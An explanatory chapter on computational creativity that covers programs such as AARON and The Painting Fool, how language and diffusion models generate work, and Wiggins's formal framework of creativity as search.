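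Colton next tried to get a program to find its own subject. *Full-FACE Poetry Generation*, by Colton, Goodwin and Veale, describes a system that starts each day by averaging the emotional ratings of the words in the previous day's *Guardian* articles. If the average is lower than usual, the system counts the day as bad. It then picks one of the five gloomiest articles on a bad day, or one of the five happiest on a good day, and extracts its key phrases.

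The program combines these phrases with similes from a collection of 21,984 found on the internet. If a travel article contains the phrase "excess baggage", for instance, a simile about the emotional baggage of a divorce can turn it into "the emotional excess baggage of a divorce". The program can also vary a simile by replacing some of its words with related ones. "As lonely as the moan of a widow" became "as sad as the groan of a widow", which makes sense, but "as kind as the heart of a dove" became "as form as the pump of a dove".

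The program writes 1,000 poems in a session and judges them by one or two of four measures:

- Relevance is the average importance, in the article, of the words in the poem.
- Mood is how close the emotional rating of the poem's words comes to the happy or gloomy end of the scale.
- Lyricism is the share of the poem's rules about rhyme and syllable counts that it satisfies.
- Flourishes are unusual words that do not come from the article, and rarer words earn more.

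The program prints the highest-ranked poem with a commentary. One poem, "Blue overalls", came from a report on the centenary of South Africa's African National Congress, in which a man in blue overalls marked "Explosives" helped to light a flame. It includes the line "blue overalls, each like a blueberry", and its commentary includes the sentence "I wanted to write something highly relevant to the original article." The program built that sentence from a log of its settings and a template its developers had written, and "wanted" means that it had selected the relevance measure.

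Colton and colleagues argue that theirs was the first poetry program to invent its own aesthetics. That seems generous, because the program could only choose one or two of four measures that they had written, which gives ten possible choices. They also found that the 1,000 poems from a given day tended to get similar scores, so the choice of measure affected the outcome less than they had hoped. The program did choose its article, its verse structure and its best poem, but Colton and colleagues chose which three of its 41 poems to publish. Researchers try to measure this kind of human filtering with the *curation coefficient*, the share of a program's output that its author would be willing to show.

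### AARON

All these programs use words, which already have meanings. A drawing program starts with lines, which need not represent anything. Harold Cohen developed AARON to find out how little it takes for a set of marks to work as an image.

In *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, Cohen (1994) recalls that the first versions of his program AARON could do little more than distinguish a figure from its background and a closed shape from an open one. But every decision, down to how it steered a single line, depended on what the program had already drawn. The lines looked freehand as a result, and museum visitors treated the drawings as pictures of something.

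In 1980 Cohen studied how young children scribble. At some point, a child's line wanders outwards and encloses the rest of the scribble. He had AARON do something similar, building a simple core and then tracing an outline around it. The resulting shapes were more complex than any he could have programmed directly, and they looked much more like objects.

AARON needed more knowledge to draw human figures. From the late 1980s, it stored the body as points in three dimensions, which Cohen measured from medical illustrations of the skeleton. He also gave it a range of values for each variable that controls posture. The most important variable is the position of the torso's centre of gravity relative to the feet. If it is in front of them, the figure seems to be moving. AARON could begin with a general plan such as "seated" and pick values that fitted it.

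The program then projected the points onto a flat picture, using perspective, and drew the nearest parts first. It never erased anything. It marked the area of each finished shape on a grid and kept later lines out of that area, so an arm would hide the part of the torso behind it.

AARON therefore had to work out which part was nearest. Cohen could not find a simple formula for this, so he wrote a large set of rules. In a simplified version of one rule, for a figure facing the viewer, the left arm is in front of the torso if the wrist is closer than the elbow, the elbow is closer than the shoulder, and the wrist has crossed the body without rising above the right shoulder.

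Colour took Cohen much longer. For years he coloured AARON's drawings by hand because he could not explain how he chose colours. He made progress in 1992, when he remembered that he had long told his students that how light or dark a colour is matters more than its hue. Rules that controlled brightness were enough to make AARON what he called a "modestly able colorist".

Cohen wrote AARON's rules, and the program settled the details of each picture without his help. Nobody drew the figures in advance, and he could not predict them. In a 1976 essay, he wrote that AARON's drawings were probably as good and as original as his own, and that he was "hopelessly outclassed" by its productivity. He conceded that the machine was extremely creative if creativity meant only making many original images.

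Harold Cohen thought that an artist continually develops an inner representation of the world, whereas his program AARON only "plays the legal moves in the current game", as he wrote in an essay quoted by his son Paul Cohen, a computer scientist, in the online magazine Right Click Save. In Boden's terms, AARON explored a conceptual space but could not transform it. It moved from abstract shapes to people because Cohen changed the program.

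In 1999 Harold Cohen said that a program's creativity is limited by its ability to change its own criteria, and that rewriting its own code would not be enough. A rule such as "control the brightness first" depends on a painter's reasons for wanting pictures to look a certain way, and AARON never contained those reasons.

Around 2010, Harold Cohen considered whether AARON could learn from his opinions of its work, but he saw several problems. The program had a record of the numbers that produced each picture, but he judged how the picture looked. He also couldn't tell which of the program's choices had made a picture succeed or fail, and art has no agreed measure of success. His son Paul thinks that newer learning methods can deal with the first two problems, but that nobody has yet built a program that develops its own criteria in the sense his father meant.

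This is a demanding standard, since many good portrait painters work in one style all their lives, and Boden would call them creative for what they find within it. But Cohen was trying to describe what mattered in his own work. He was also careful about what he claimed for AARON, writing in 1994 that it showed machines could do some things that people had assumed required thought and creativity, but not that machines could think or be creative.

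In 2010 Harold Cohen described his dialogue with his painting program AARON as an example of machine creativity, "albeit a small one". He also recalled a personal crisis when a new version could do all its drawing and colouring without him, because he felt the dialogue had ended.

### The Painting Fool

Colton wanted people to take his software, The Painting Fool, seriously as an artist in its own right. It grew out of a photo filter he began around 2001, as he recounts in *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project* (Colton and Pérez Ferrer, 2026). The program divided a photograph into regions of colour and filled them with simulated paint, pastel or pencil strokes. At that stage, the photographer and the programmer made nearly all the artistic decisions, and Colton then tried to hand some of them over to the software.

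One version took key phrases from a news story, searched for photographs online and combined them into a collage. For an article about war, it assembled a bomber, an explosion, a mother and baby, and a field of war graves. Colton and Wiggins call the images poignant, but the program did not evaluate its collages. Photographers had made each image moving, and viewers connected the baby with the graves.

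The skyline experiment went further by letting HR invent the scoring formulas, which were closer to what Cohen meant by criteria. Colton's original formula rewarded certain correlations between the size, shape, colour and position of the rectangles. For example, rewarding a positive correlation between height and closeness to the centre would favour scenes with the tallest buildings in the middle.

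HR combined the same ingredients into its own formulas, one of which led to the buildings stacked on top of each other. *Automatic Invention of Fitness Functions with Application to Scene Generation* (2008) also applies the method to flower arrangements.

The formula dealt only with correlations between rectangles and contained nothing about gravity. Colton and Wiggins count the stacked buildings as a novel idea because they break the constraints of reality, but the program had no such constraint to break. The people looking at the picture were the ones who saw something daring. HR did produce a standard that Colton had not written, which AARON could not do, but it had no way in the experiment to test whether that standard was any good for skylines.

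A high score did not guarantee an interesting picture, even when people had written the scoring formula. In their evolutionary art, Colton and Wiggins often preferred images from the second-best tenth of the population, which were less predictable than the top-scoring ones. Other artists avoid the need for a formula by having a person pick favourites from each generation of images, but then the program no longer does the judging.

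For a festival in Paris in 2013, The Painting Fool painted visitors' portraits in a mood it took from newspaper articles. It aimed for a quality such as "busy", used machine-vision software to check whether the portrait had it, and used the result when choosing materials later. After about 100 portraits, it had learned that pencils suited bleak pictures but not vibrant ones, Colton told Smithsonian Magazine in *These Abstract Portraits Were Painted By An Artificial Intelligence Program*. This feedback changed how the program tried to achieve an effect, but not which effects it aimed for.

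Since about 2020 Colton has added models trained on large collections of images, which can do much of what he had programmed by hand. Colton and Pérez Ferrer still think it reasonable to say that the creativity comes more from the programmer than from the program.

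## How do learned models make songs, poems and pictures?

The image models that Colton added to The Painting Fool are learned models, which means their behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from handwritten rules about composition or brushstrokes. The programmer supplies the examples, the general form of the calculation and a way of measuring mistakes. A training procedure then makes small changes to a large set of numbers, called weights, for as long as the mistakes keep getting smaller.

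### Todd's melody network

In 1989, Peter Todd built one of the first networks that learned to write melodies. His most influential design, which Briot (2020) explains in *From Artificial Neural Networks to Deep Learning for Music Generation*, produced one note at a time from an input with two parts. The first, which Todd called the plan, was a number, such as 0.7, that stood for a particular melody. The second, the context, was a fading record of the notes so far.

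To train the network, Todd chose a melody, set its plan number and emptied the context. The network produced a first note, and the training procedure compared it with the real one and adjusted the weights. The note then went into the context, the network produced a second note, and so on to the end of the tune. Todd repeated this for several melodies, each with its own plan number.

Todd could then enter a number not used in training, partway between those of two learned melodies, and get a new tune that mixed features of both. The melodies blended because the same weights had to produce both, not because Todd had written a rule for blending them.

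Todd saw that the network could learn only short sequences and that its new melodies had no overall structure, a problem Markov chains also had. He suggested that a second network, working more slowly, could give the first a plan for each section. Briot sees this as a forerunner of systems such as Google's MusicVAE, which also works at more than one level.

CONCERT was a neural network that composed in the style of a set of melodies. Mozer and Soukup (1990), in *Connectionist Music Composition Based on Melodic and Stylistic Constraints*, presented it as an extension of the Markov chain tables that give the probability of each next note.

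The programmer's judgement still shaped programs that learned from examples. In 1988 a researcher named Lewis trained a network to tell well-formed five-note melodies from bad ones. He then had a program gradually adjust random notes until the network classified them as well formed. The new melodies moved mostly by steps and by the intervals of a simple chord. But Lewis had composed the 30 good examples himself using just those kinds of movement, so the network had learned his rule without his having to state it.

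Learning from examples is most useful when the rules are too many or too obscure to write down. Ebcioğlu's program CHORAL needed about 350 rules to harmonise chorales. In March 2019 Google marked Bach's birthday with a web page that added three voices to any melody a visitor entered, using Coconet, a network that had learned from 306 chorales. Coconet didn't need a handwritten rule about parallel fifths, but nobody can find that rule by inspecting the network, as they could with CHORAL.

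### One token at a time

Like Todd's network, a language model writes one small piece at a time. Each piece, called a token, is a word or part of a word. To continue a text, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 or more. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation, a few hundred times for a sonnet.

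Training uses the same task, predicting the next token. The model receives a passage that somebody wrote and assigns probabilities to the tokens that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text.

A language model chooses each token by a random draw, as Hiller and Isaacson's program did for the last movement of the *Illiac Suite*, but it gets the probabilities differently. A Markov chain with a 50,000-token vocabulary and a memory of three tokens would need a table of about six billion billion entries, nearly all of them empty. A language model instead computes the probabilities from the text so far, often many thousands of tokens, using a mechanism called attention that lets any earlier word affect the next one. Similar passages get similar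 probabilities, so the model can continue a passage that nobody has written before. It can also return in the last line of a poem to an image from the first, which a Markov chain could do only by accident.

The same method works for sound. A learned encoder compresses a recording into a long sequence of codes from a fixed list. A second model learns to continue such sequences, and a decoder turns the codes it produces back into audio. Because the codes represent the whole recording, the system generates voices, drums and room acoustics together, without needing a written score. Other music systems use diffusion, the method behind most image generators.

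### Temperature

Users and programmers can change how adventurous the random draw is through a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ* / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*sⱼ* / *T*) over all tokens *j*

Here *s* is a token's score, *T* is the temperature and exp is the exponential function. Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities, rounded, are:

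| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A higher temperature shifts probability from the most likely token to less likely ones without changing their order. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so it writes the same text every time.

People often call temperature the creativity setting, and raising it does make surprising words more common. But a real vocabulary contains a few suitable words and a huge number of unsuitable ones. Suppose one suitable word has a score of 12 and 10,000 unsuitable words have a score of 0. At temperature 1, the program picks the suitable word about 94 per cent of the time. At 1.5, each unsuitable word still has less than a one-in-10,000 chance, but together they have a 77 per cent chance. One absurd word affects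 everything after it, because the model continues from text that now includes that word.

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two stronger language models ranked the three responses to each prompt for creativity. One placed the response generated at 1.5 last on 499 prompts, and the other did so on all 500. Three of the researchers ranked 150 sets without knowing the temperatures and agreed almost every time. All the judges had instructions to penalise incoherence, so the result partly reflects a decision that nonsense is not creative, though that is the usual view.

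The researchers also found that a temperature of 1.5 moved about 13 percentage points of probability away from the tokens that the model had originally scored as plausible. This probably understates the shift, since they calculated it from the 200 highest-scoring tokens, and in 88 per cent of positions the program had drawn a token from outside those 200. The judges only slightly preferred a temperature of 0.8 to one of 0.3.

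An earlier experiment by Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), found a milder effect. They asked one model to "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and 36 people rated 31 of the stories. Each extra unit of temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and made the stories about 0.24 points harder to follow. The stories probably stayed readable even at high temperatures because the model could choose only from the 50 likeliest tokens at each step, which excluded the many unlikely, absurd words.

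Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared the meanings of 100 stories at each temperature. Stories generated at higher temperatures covered much the same range of meanings as those generated at lower ones, and a high temperature mainly made unusual stories turn up sooner. The study was small and used only one prompt, but the finding fits the formula, because temperature changes how often the program picks the model's less likely options without adding new ones.

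Unusual wording may not be creative, even when it makes sense. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), expert writers made 8,618 judgements about expressions in human and machine writing. Of the quarter of expressions with the rarest word sequences, about 91 per cent did not strike the writers as creative.

### From noise to a picture

Diffusion models generate a whole image at once and improve it in steps. For training, a program takes a picture and mixes it with random static, like the snow on an untuned television:

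noisy image = √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × static

The network is trained on pictures with varying amounts of static added and learns to estimate how each pixel should change to restore the original. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure static, makes a small correction, and repeats the process at slightly lower noise levels until the static is gone. In a system that works from written descriptions, the network also receives captions during training, so the user's words influence every correction. Lewis's earlier program similarly adjusted random notes until they formed a melody.

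There is a puzzle here, which Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out to solve. With a finite collection of training pictures, it is possible to write down the best possible correction exactly. For a noisy image *x*, it is

1/(1 − *a*) × the sum, over all training pictures *y*, of *W* × (√*a* × *y* − *x*)

where *W* is the probability that *x* started out as the picture *y*. Each training picture pulls the image towards itself, and the likelier it is to be the original, the harder it pulls.

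A training set might contain just two pictures, each a single pixel, with black as −1 and white as +1. When *a* is 0.5, a pixel whose current value is 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of having started out white, so the pull towards white is stronger. If its value is still 0.3 when *a* reaches 0.9, the chance is over 99 per cent, because so little static remains that a black pixel would be very unlikely to have that value. Any movement towards white also raises the probability of white, which strengthens the next pull, and by the end the pixel is exactly white.

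The same is true of whole pictures. A network that learned its task perfectly would turn every patch of static into an exact copy of one of its training pictures. So when diffusion models produce original images, it is because they have learned the task imperfectly. Researchers had to explain why these models' errors give useful results, since most errors in this calculation would produce a mess.

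### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli traced the useful failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Such a network calculates each pixel's correction from a small neighbourhood around it, and it performs the same calculation everywhere in the image. It therefore cannot compare the whole image with whole training pictures, and can at best match each small patch to a patch from any position in any training picture. Different parts of the image come to resemble different originals, forming a mosaic whose details look like the training pictures but which matches none of them as a whole.

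In the simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white picture, and the neighbourhoods are three pixels by three. A model that learned perfectly would produce only those two pictures. Under the local rule, a finished picture is acceptable if every pixel has the same colour as the majority of the nine pixels centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide pass this test, as do many other patterns, although the training set contains no stripes. The number of acceptable pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

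The theory makes unusually precise predictions. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same static to their formula and to trained networks, and compared the resulting images one by one. They used four sets of small pictures, showing digits, clothes, faces, and animals and vehicles. For the best-matched type of network on each set, the median *r*² was between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The only thing they had to measure in the trained networks was the size of the neighbourhood, which shrinks as the image becomes clearer.

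The formula predicted the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. In the last stages the neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves are elsewhere. Cope's program EMI also recombined fragments of existing works, but it took its overall plan from a real piece, whereas the patch mosaic has no such plan.

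Most current image generators use attention, which connects distant parts of the picture and can make the whole coherent. When Kamb and Ganguli tested their formula on a network with attention, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, though a formula for pure copying reached only 0.48. In many cases the network's image looked like the predicted mosaic with a coherent object carved out of it. The theory therefore explains small convolutional networks very well, but only partly explains the systems people actually use. It describes what Boden called combinational creativity and gives no mechanism for changing the rules of a style.

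A similar argument applies more loosely to language models. Nearly every long passage in the training text occurs only once, so a model that perfectly recorded what followed each passage would only reproduce the text. Language models do reproduce some passages word for word. Mostly, though, a model's weights have to fit many similar passages at once, as Todd's had to fit two melodies, and this produces continuations found in none of them.

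### What current systems can make

By late 2026, a chatbot can write a competent sonnet, song lyric or short story on any subject in seconds, and revise it on request. Song generators turn a typed description or a set of lyrics into a finished recording with singing and accompaniment. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) notes that image generators are very good at realistic scenes that match the user's request but struggle to produce anything truly novel.

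Researchers have moved on to longer and more practical tasks. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in Seoul where researchers presented tests of AI systems on long works of fiction, audio drama, typography, slide editing and video game development. One invited speaker, Ben Zhao, was more worried about quantity than quality, and warned that low-grade generated music could overwhelm working musicians on streaming services. Singla and colleagues say that recent tests of creativity mostly measure its combinational and exploratory forms, so the tests reveal little about whether a model could transform a style.

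They also report that a model's answers tend to resemble one another and those of other models. Part of the cause is post-training, when developers take a language model that has learned from raw text and train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training makes the model more useful but narrows the range of what it writes. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy, for the reasons above, and several groups have tried to change the training instead.

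### Training for originality

In 2017 the leading way to generate images was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images from random numbers, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued in *CAN* that a generator trained this way on paintings has no reason to do anything except imitate them.

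The Creative Adversarial Network trains its discriminator both to recognise art and to sort paintings into 25 styles, from Early Renaissance to Pop Art, using 75,753 labelled examples. The generator does well if the discriminator classifies its image as art but cannot assign it to a style. This follows the psychologist Colin Martindale's theory that audiences get used to any style, so artists have to keep making their work more stimulating, but only slightly, or people will recoil.

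The generator's penalty rises steeply as the discriminator becomes more confident about an image's style. If there were only two styles, the penalty would be 1.39 for an image that the discriminator gave even odds, 2.41 at odds of 90 to 10, and 4.62 at 99 to 1. The penalty has no upper limit, so the generator cannot do well just by producing good imitations of Impressionism.

Without the second signal, Elgammal and colleagues' otherwise identical system produced recognisable attempts at portraits, landscapes and religious scenes. When the generator received the signal, it produced mostly abstract images, which viewers in one test took for an artist's work slightly more than half the time. This is good evidence that the signal pushed the images away from familiar styles, but weaker evidence of creativity, since an image can be hard to classify because it is vague. The researchers had also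 decided in advance what would count as originality, and the generator could only pursue that. Bundy's remark that anyone can transform a theory by deleting an axiom seems to apply here too.

Few generative models have creativity built into their training objective. Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, names the Creative Adversarial Network as a notable example and says that most developers rely on scale and varied data instead. Since 2025, however, several projects have built creativity into the training objectives of language models.

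Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, started from a standard method of post-training, in which the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to make the better one more likely. They took their pairs from a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to creativity tests, which people had already rated. Then they gave each preferred answer a weight, made up of four scores:

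- diversity, or how far its meaning is from that of the other preferred answers to the prompt
- novelty, or how much the spread of meanings among its words differs from what is usual in those answers
- surprise, or how improbable another language model finds it
- quality, according to a model trained to predict which answers people prefer

The weights make an unusual good answer count for more in training than a predictable good one, but they do not change which answer wins. This matters because surprise alone would favour gibberish. In tests by Ismayilzada and colleagues, the resulting models produced more novel, diverse and surprising answers than the much larger GPT-4o, while keeping quality high.

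A later test suggests that this method can make a model's writing less relevant to the prompt. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) asked a small model trained by this method to write stories. The plots varied much more than those of the ordinary version, but their relevance score fell from 3.99 to 3.09 out of 5.

Sahu and colleagues took a different approach, using the fact that a model's writing is more varied before post-training. They had versions of a model from before and after post-training write together. The later version supplied the punctuation and the words that were easy to predict, and the earlier version supplied words where many would do. They marked the earlier version's passages and trained the later version on 12,000 of these marked texts. The trained model inserts the markers itself, switching to a freer style partway through a story.

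People rated the more freely trained model's stories as more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. Sahu and colleagues say that quality did not suffer, and a model trained on human judgements of writing gave higher marks in four of the five cases. But the scores for coherence and relevance fell in all five. A model that had been through the freer training also learned more from later practice on mathematics problems.

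Developers can also get more variety without retraining a model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes restoring some of a model's original layers after post-training, which, unlike temperature, changes the probabilities the model starts from. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) keep the model unchanged and vary its standing instructions. Their program evolves a set of instructions that produce very different responses, discards any that lower quality too much, and picks one at random for each request. On a scale from 1 to 5, average novelty rose from 1.00 to 3.34 and quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Chen and colleagues define novelty as distance from the same model's usual answers, so a response can score well and still be familiar to any reader.

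*Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) steers generation towards images to which the model assigns a low probability. It improves on ConceptLab, an older method that works by exclusion. When prompted for a new kind of vehicle, ConceptLab first produces jeeps and buses, and produces something stranger only after excluding them.

All these methods need a way to tell the model which unusual results are good, and this is their weak point. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) uses other language models as graders, working from checklists, so the model learns whatever the graders reward. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a dedicated judge of stories, which matched people's judgements of creativity 68 per cent of the time. If the judge was choosing between two stories, guessing would have been right half the time.

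*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) scores generated images without asking for a verdict on them. One model generates an image, and a second, the Appraiser, practices on it for a few rounds. The reward is how much the Appraiser improves. A familiar image gets a low reward because there is nothing left to learn from it, and random static gets a low reward because nothing about it can be learned quickly. The reward is highest for images that are strange at first but soon make sense, an idea close to the compression progress that Schmidhuber proposed as a measure of interest. Using only this reward and leaving the image generator's weights unchanged, Ren obtained styles and combinations of concepts that the generator did not produce by itself.

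## Can creativity be described as a search?

CHORAL and McGonagall each search through a large set of possible artefacts and keep a few. Geraint Wiggins based a general description of creative systems, human or machine, on this kind of search. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), he tried to make Boden's idea of a conceptual space exact enough to reason about, because critics had dismissed it as vague. Researchers call the result the Creative Systems Framework.

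In AI, a search program starts from one possibility and follows rules to reach others until it finds one worth keeping. In the framework, an artefact that hasn't been made yet is a possibility that nobody has reached.

### The four main parts

- U, the universe, contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones.
- R is the set of rules that mark out the conceptual space, such as the rules of a style.
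- T is the set of rules by which a particular creator moves from one concept to the next.
- E is the set of rules that decide which concepts have value.

For example, let U be all 7⁴ = 2,401 four-note melodies that use the seven white notes in one octave of the piano. R requires the first and last notes to be C, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 melodies. The rules of value, E, forbid two equal notes in a row. The second note can then be any of the six notes other than C, and the third any of the five that differ from both C and the second, so 6 × 5 = 30 of the 49 melodies are valuable under E.

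The composer starts from C-C-C-C, and T allows only one kind of move, changing both middle notes together to the same new note. The composer can therefore reach only seven melodies, including the starting one, from C-C-C-C and C-D-D-C up to C-B-B-C. All seven have the same note twice in a row, so none is valuable under E, although the style contains 30 melodies that are.

Wiggins writes the conceptual space as ⟦R⟧(U). The double brackets turn the rules R into a function that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and concepts that score at least 0.5 belong to the space. Each step of the search takes an ordered list of concepts and returns a new list. A step can use several concepts at once, so T may include ways of combining two melodies. It can also use R and E, as a composer who knows the style and has good taste might, but the composer in the example uses neither.

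Wiggins's own universe is much larger than 2,401 melodies. It has to be larger than the conceptual space so that a transformation can bring in something from outside that space. He also doesn't limit it to one art form, because that would rule out ideas borrowed from other fields by analogy.

### Why the style and the technique are separate

Wiggins separates the rules that decide what belongs in a conceptual space (R) from the rules for producing things in it (T), a distinction Boden did not make. He does so because two people can share a style and differ in what they can do with it. An expert organist and a student have the same R for chorales in the style of Bach, but their T differs, so the organist can harmonise a melody at sight while the student struggles to do it at all.

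R usually represents what many people agree counts as a chorale or a sonnet, whereas T belongs to one creator. Separating the two also makes it possible to describe an artefact that the style allows but a given creator cannot reach, such as the 30 good melodies.

R and E are separate because a bad poem is still a poem. Boden separated them less clearly. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) point out in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* that she defined a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a social group both knows and values, which suggests that everything in it has value by default.

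### Finding nothing, and finding something outside

Wiggins calls the composer's problem generative uninspiration, meaning that valued melodies exist but the composer's search misses them. The problem is worse if R excludes every melody that meets E, which Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration. If E required four different notes, for example, U would contain 840 valued melodies, but the style would contain none, because R requires C at both ends. If E required five different notes, no four-note melody could satisfy it, and the case would be hopeless until the system's designer intervened.

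A creator can also wander out of the style, since nothing guarantees that T respects R. Wiggins calls this aberration, and chose the negative word to reflect the hostility that new styles often meet. He sorts aberrations by how many of the stray artefacts have value. Three other techniques for the composer, all starting from C-C-C-C, show the possibilities:

| Notes the composer can change | Melodies reached | Outside R | Outside R and valued | Type of aberration |
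|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and last, to the same note | 7 | 6 | 6 | Perfect |
| Second and last, independently | 49 | 42 | 36 | Productive |
| Last two, to the same note | 7 | 6 | 0 | Pointless |

Wiggins suggests using the stray artefacts as training examples for a learning procedure. If the aberration is pointless, only T should change, so that the creator stops producing them. If it is productive, R should expand to include the good ones and T should change to avoid the rest. If it is perfect, R should expand to include them all.

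He does not specify which melodies the procedure should learn to exclude. In the perfect case, the composer has found six melodies such as C-D-C-D. If the procedure must exclude every other melody outside the old style, the new space has 55 melodies, and the new rule amounts to the old one plus a list of exceptions. If it need not exclude anything, it could settle on any space up to all 2,401 melodies, and a space containing every melody does not define a style. A musician would want a rule somewhere in between, and the framework does not provide one.

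### Changing T and changing R

Suppose the composer learns to change one middle note at a time. The composer can then reach any of the 49 melodies in at most two moves, including all 30 that are valuable under E, such as C-D-F-C. These melodies already belonged to the style, so finding them is exploratory creativity in Boden's sense. Wiggins calls the change of technique "T-transformational" and notes that Boden's scheme has no explicit counterpart for it.

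If R changes instead, so that a melody must begin on C but can end anywhere, the space grows from 49 melodies to 343, and the number valued under E grows from 30 to 216. The new rules allow C-D-C-D, which the old ones excluded. This is transformational creativity in Boden's sense, and Wiggins calls it "R-transformational". Boden's favourite example was the chemist August Kekulé's discovery that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had allowed only chains, so his discovery changed which structures could count as molecules.

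After R changes, a composer who keeps the original technique of moving both middle notes together still writes the same seven melodies. The composer needs a new T to write the newly allowed ones.

Boden thought transformation was the deeper kind of creativity, but Wiggins doubts that its products are more creative than those of exploration. Adding the single melody D-C-D-C to the style would technically be a transformation, though it would only enlarge the style from 49 melodies to 50. Exploration may lead to something extraordinary in a part of the existing space that nobody else could reach.

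He thinks the distinction is easier to justify by looking at the creator. He argues that a creator must be in some sense aware of the current rules to search among possible ones, and that somebody who breaks them by accident is only lucky. This is a strict requirement, since artists often cannot state the rules they follow. A painter whose style changed gradually over ten years, and who never put the old style into words, might not meet it.

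### A search over rules

Wiggins formalises Bundy's idea of transformation as generation at a higher level by treating the rules themselves as things to search for. R and T are expressions in a language, so the set of all possible expressions can serve as a universe. To search this universe, the creator needs rules for which rule sets are well formed, a technique for getting from one rule set to another, and rules for which ones have value. Transformational creativity then has the same structure as exploratory creativity, with rule sets in place of melodies.

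In the toy example, a rule set might fix each of the four positions to one of the seven notes or leave it free, which gives 8⁴, or 4,096, possible versions of R. The current one fixes C in the first and last positions. If the higher-level technique fixes or frees one position at a time, it can reach the wider style described above in one move, by freeing the last note.

In *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012), Graeme Ritchie, one of the researchers behind McGonagall, fixes several details of Wiggins's framework. He gives each system its own smaller universe, such as all possible grids of coloured pixels, and makes the rule language optional. He also lets a search begin from any set of existing concepts, whereas Wiggins always began from an empty concept. The composer who starts from C-C-C-C is therefore using Ritchie's version.

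Ritchie's most important repair is to the higher-level search. In Wiggins's version, this search covered single expressions, although a creative system needs three sets of rules. Wiggins also defined when a possible system was acceptable, valued or reachable, but not when one system was a transformation of another. Ritchie's version searches complete triples, each consisting of an acceptability rating, a value rating and a search method. One system is a revision of another if the higher-level search can reach it from the other, and it is a transformation only if the acceptability rating has also changed.

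By this definition, learning to move one middle note at a time is a revision, and freeing the last note is a transformation. HR's new formulas for scoring skylines would be a revision too, because they changed which skylines counted as good but not what counted as a skyline. Ritchie admits that changing the rating of one artefact is enough for a transformation, and says that anyone who thinks of transformation as radical might want to tighten the definition.

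He also shows how to compare techniques by the average or best value of what they reach in a given number of steps. After one step from C-C-C-C, neither the composer's old technique nor the new one has reached a valued melody. After two steps, the new technique has reached all 49 melodies, 61 per cent of which have value, while the old one still hasn't reached any valued ones.

### What makes a rule set good?

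A search over rule sets needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. If the programmer has to supply it, the framework may only have moved the hard part of creativity from judging works to judging rule sets.

Wiggins proposes to derive the higher standard from the lower one. As a minimum, a new rule set has value if it leads to new concepts that already count as valuable under E. In the toy example, this test is far too easy to pass. If the technique can reach every melody the rules allow, 2,863 of the 4,096 rule sets pass. The test rejects only the 1,190 that force two equal notes to be next to each other and 43 others that keep C at both ends.

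Stricter versions also have problems. Counting the new valued melodies favours the rule set that leaves every position free. That rule set allows all 2,401 melodies, 1,512 of them valued, but it abolishes the style. Measuring the proportion of valued melodies favours rule sets that fix all four notes and so reduce the style to a single tune, since a style that consists only of C-D-C-D scores 100 per cent. A useful standard would need to account for how much freedom a style should allow, which E does not specify.

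Wiggins's approach works better where the standards for judging ideas (E) do not depend on the rules that define the possible ideas (R). Chemists could judge Kekulé's ring by whether it explained their data, as they had judged chains. In art, people often learn to value a new style only after it exists. Wiggins accepts that creators who begin with the same R may disagree about a new one because their values differ, and he leaves the question of how E itself changes to later work. The objection therefore does not refute his claim that transformation has the structure of a search, but it shows that the claim explains little about how artists come to prefer new rules.

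Researchers have since proposed other ways to guide the higher level. Grace and Maher, in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, use surprising events to prompt a system to transform its space. Surprise helps determine when to look for new rules, but a surprising event may be worthless. Miller and Jhala (2019), in *An observer-oriented theory of creativity for the evaluation of creative systems*, extend the framework so that artefacts are judged relative to an observer, which makes it explicit that somebody has to hold the values in E.

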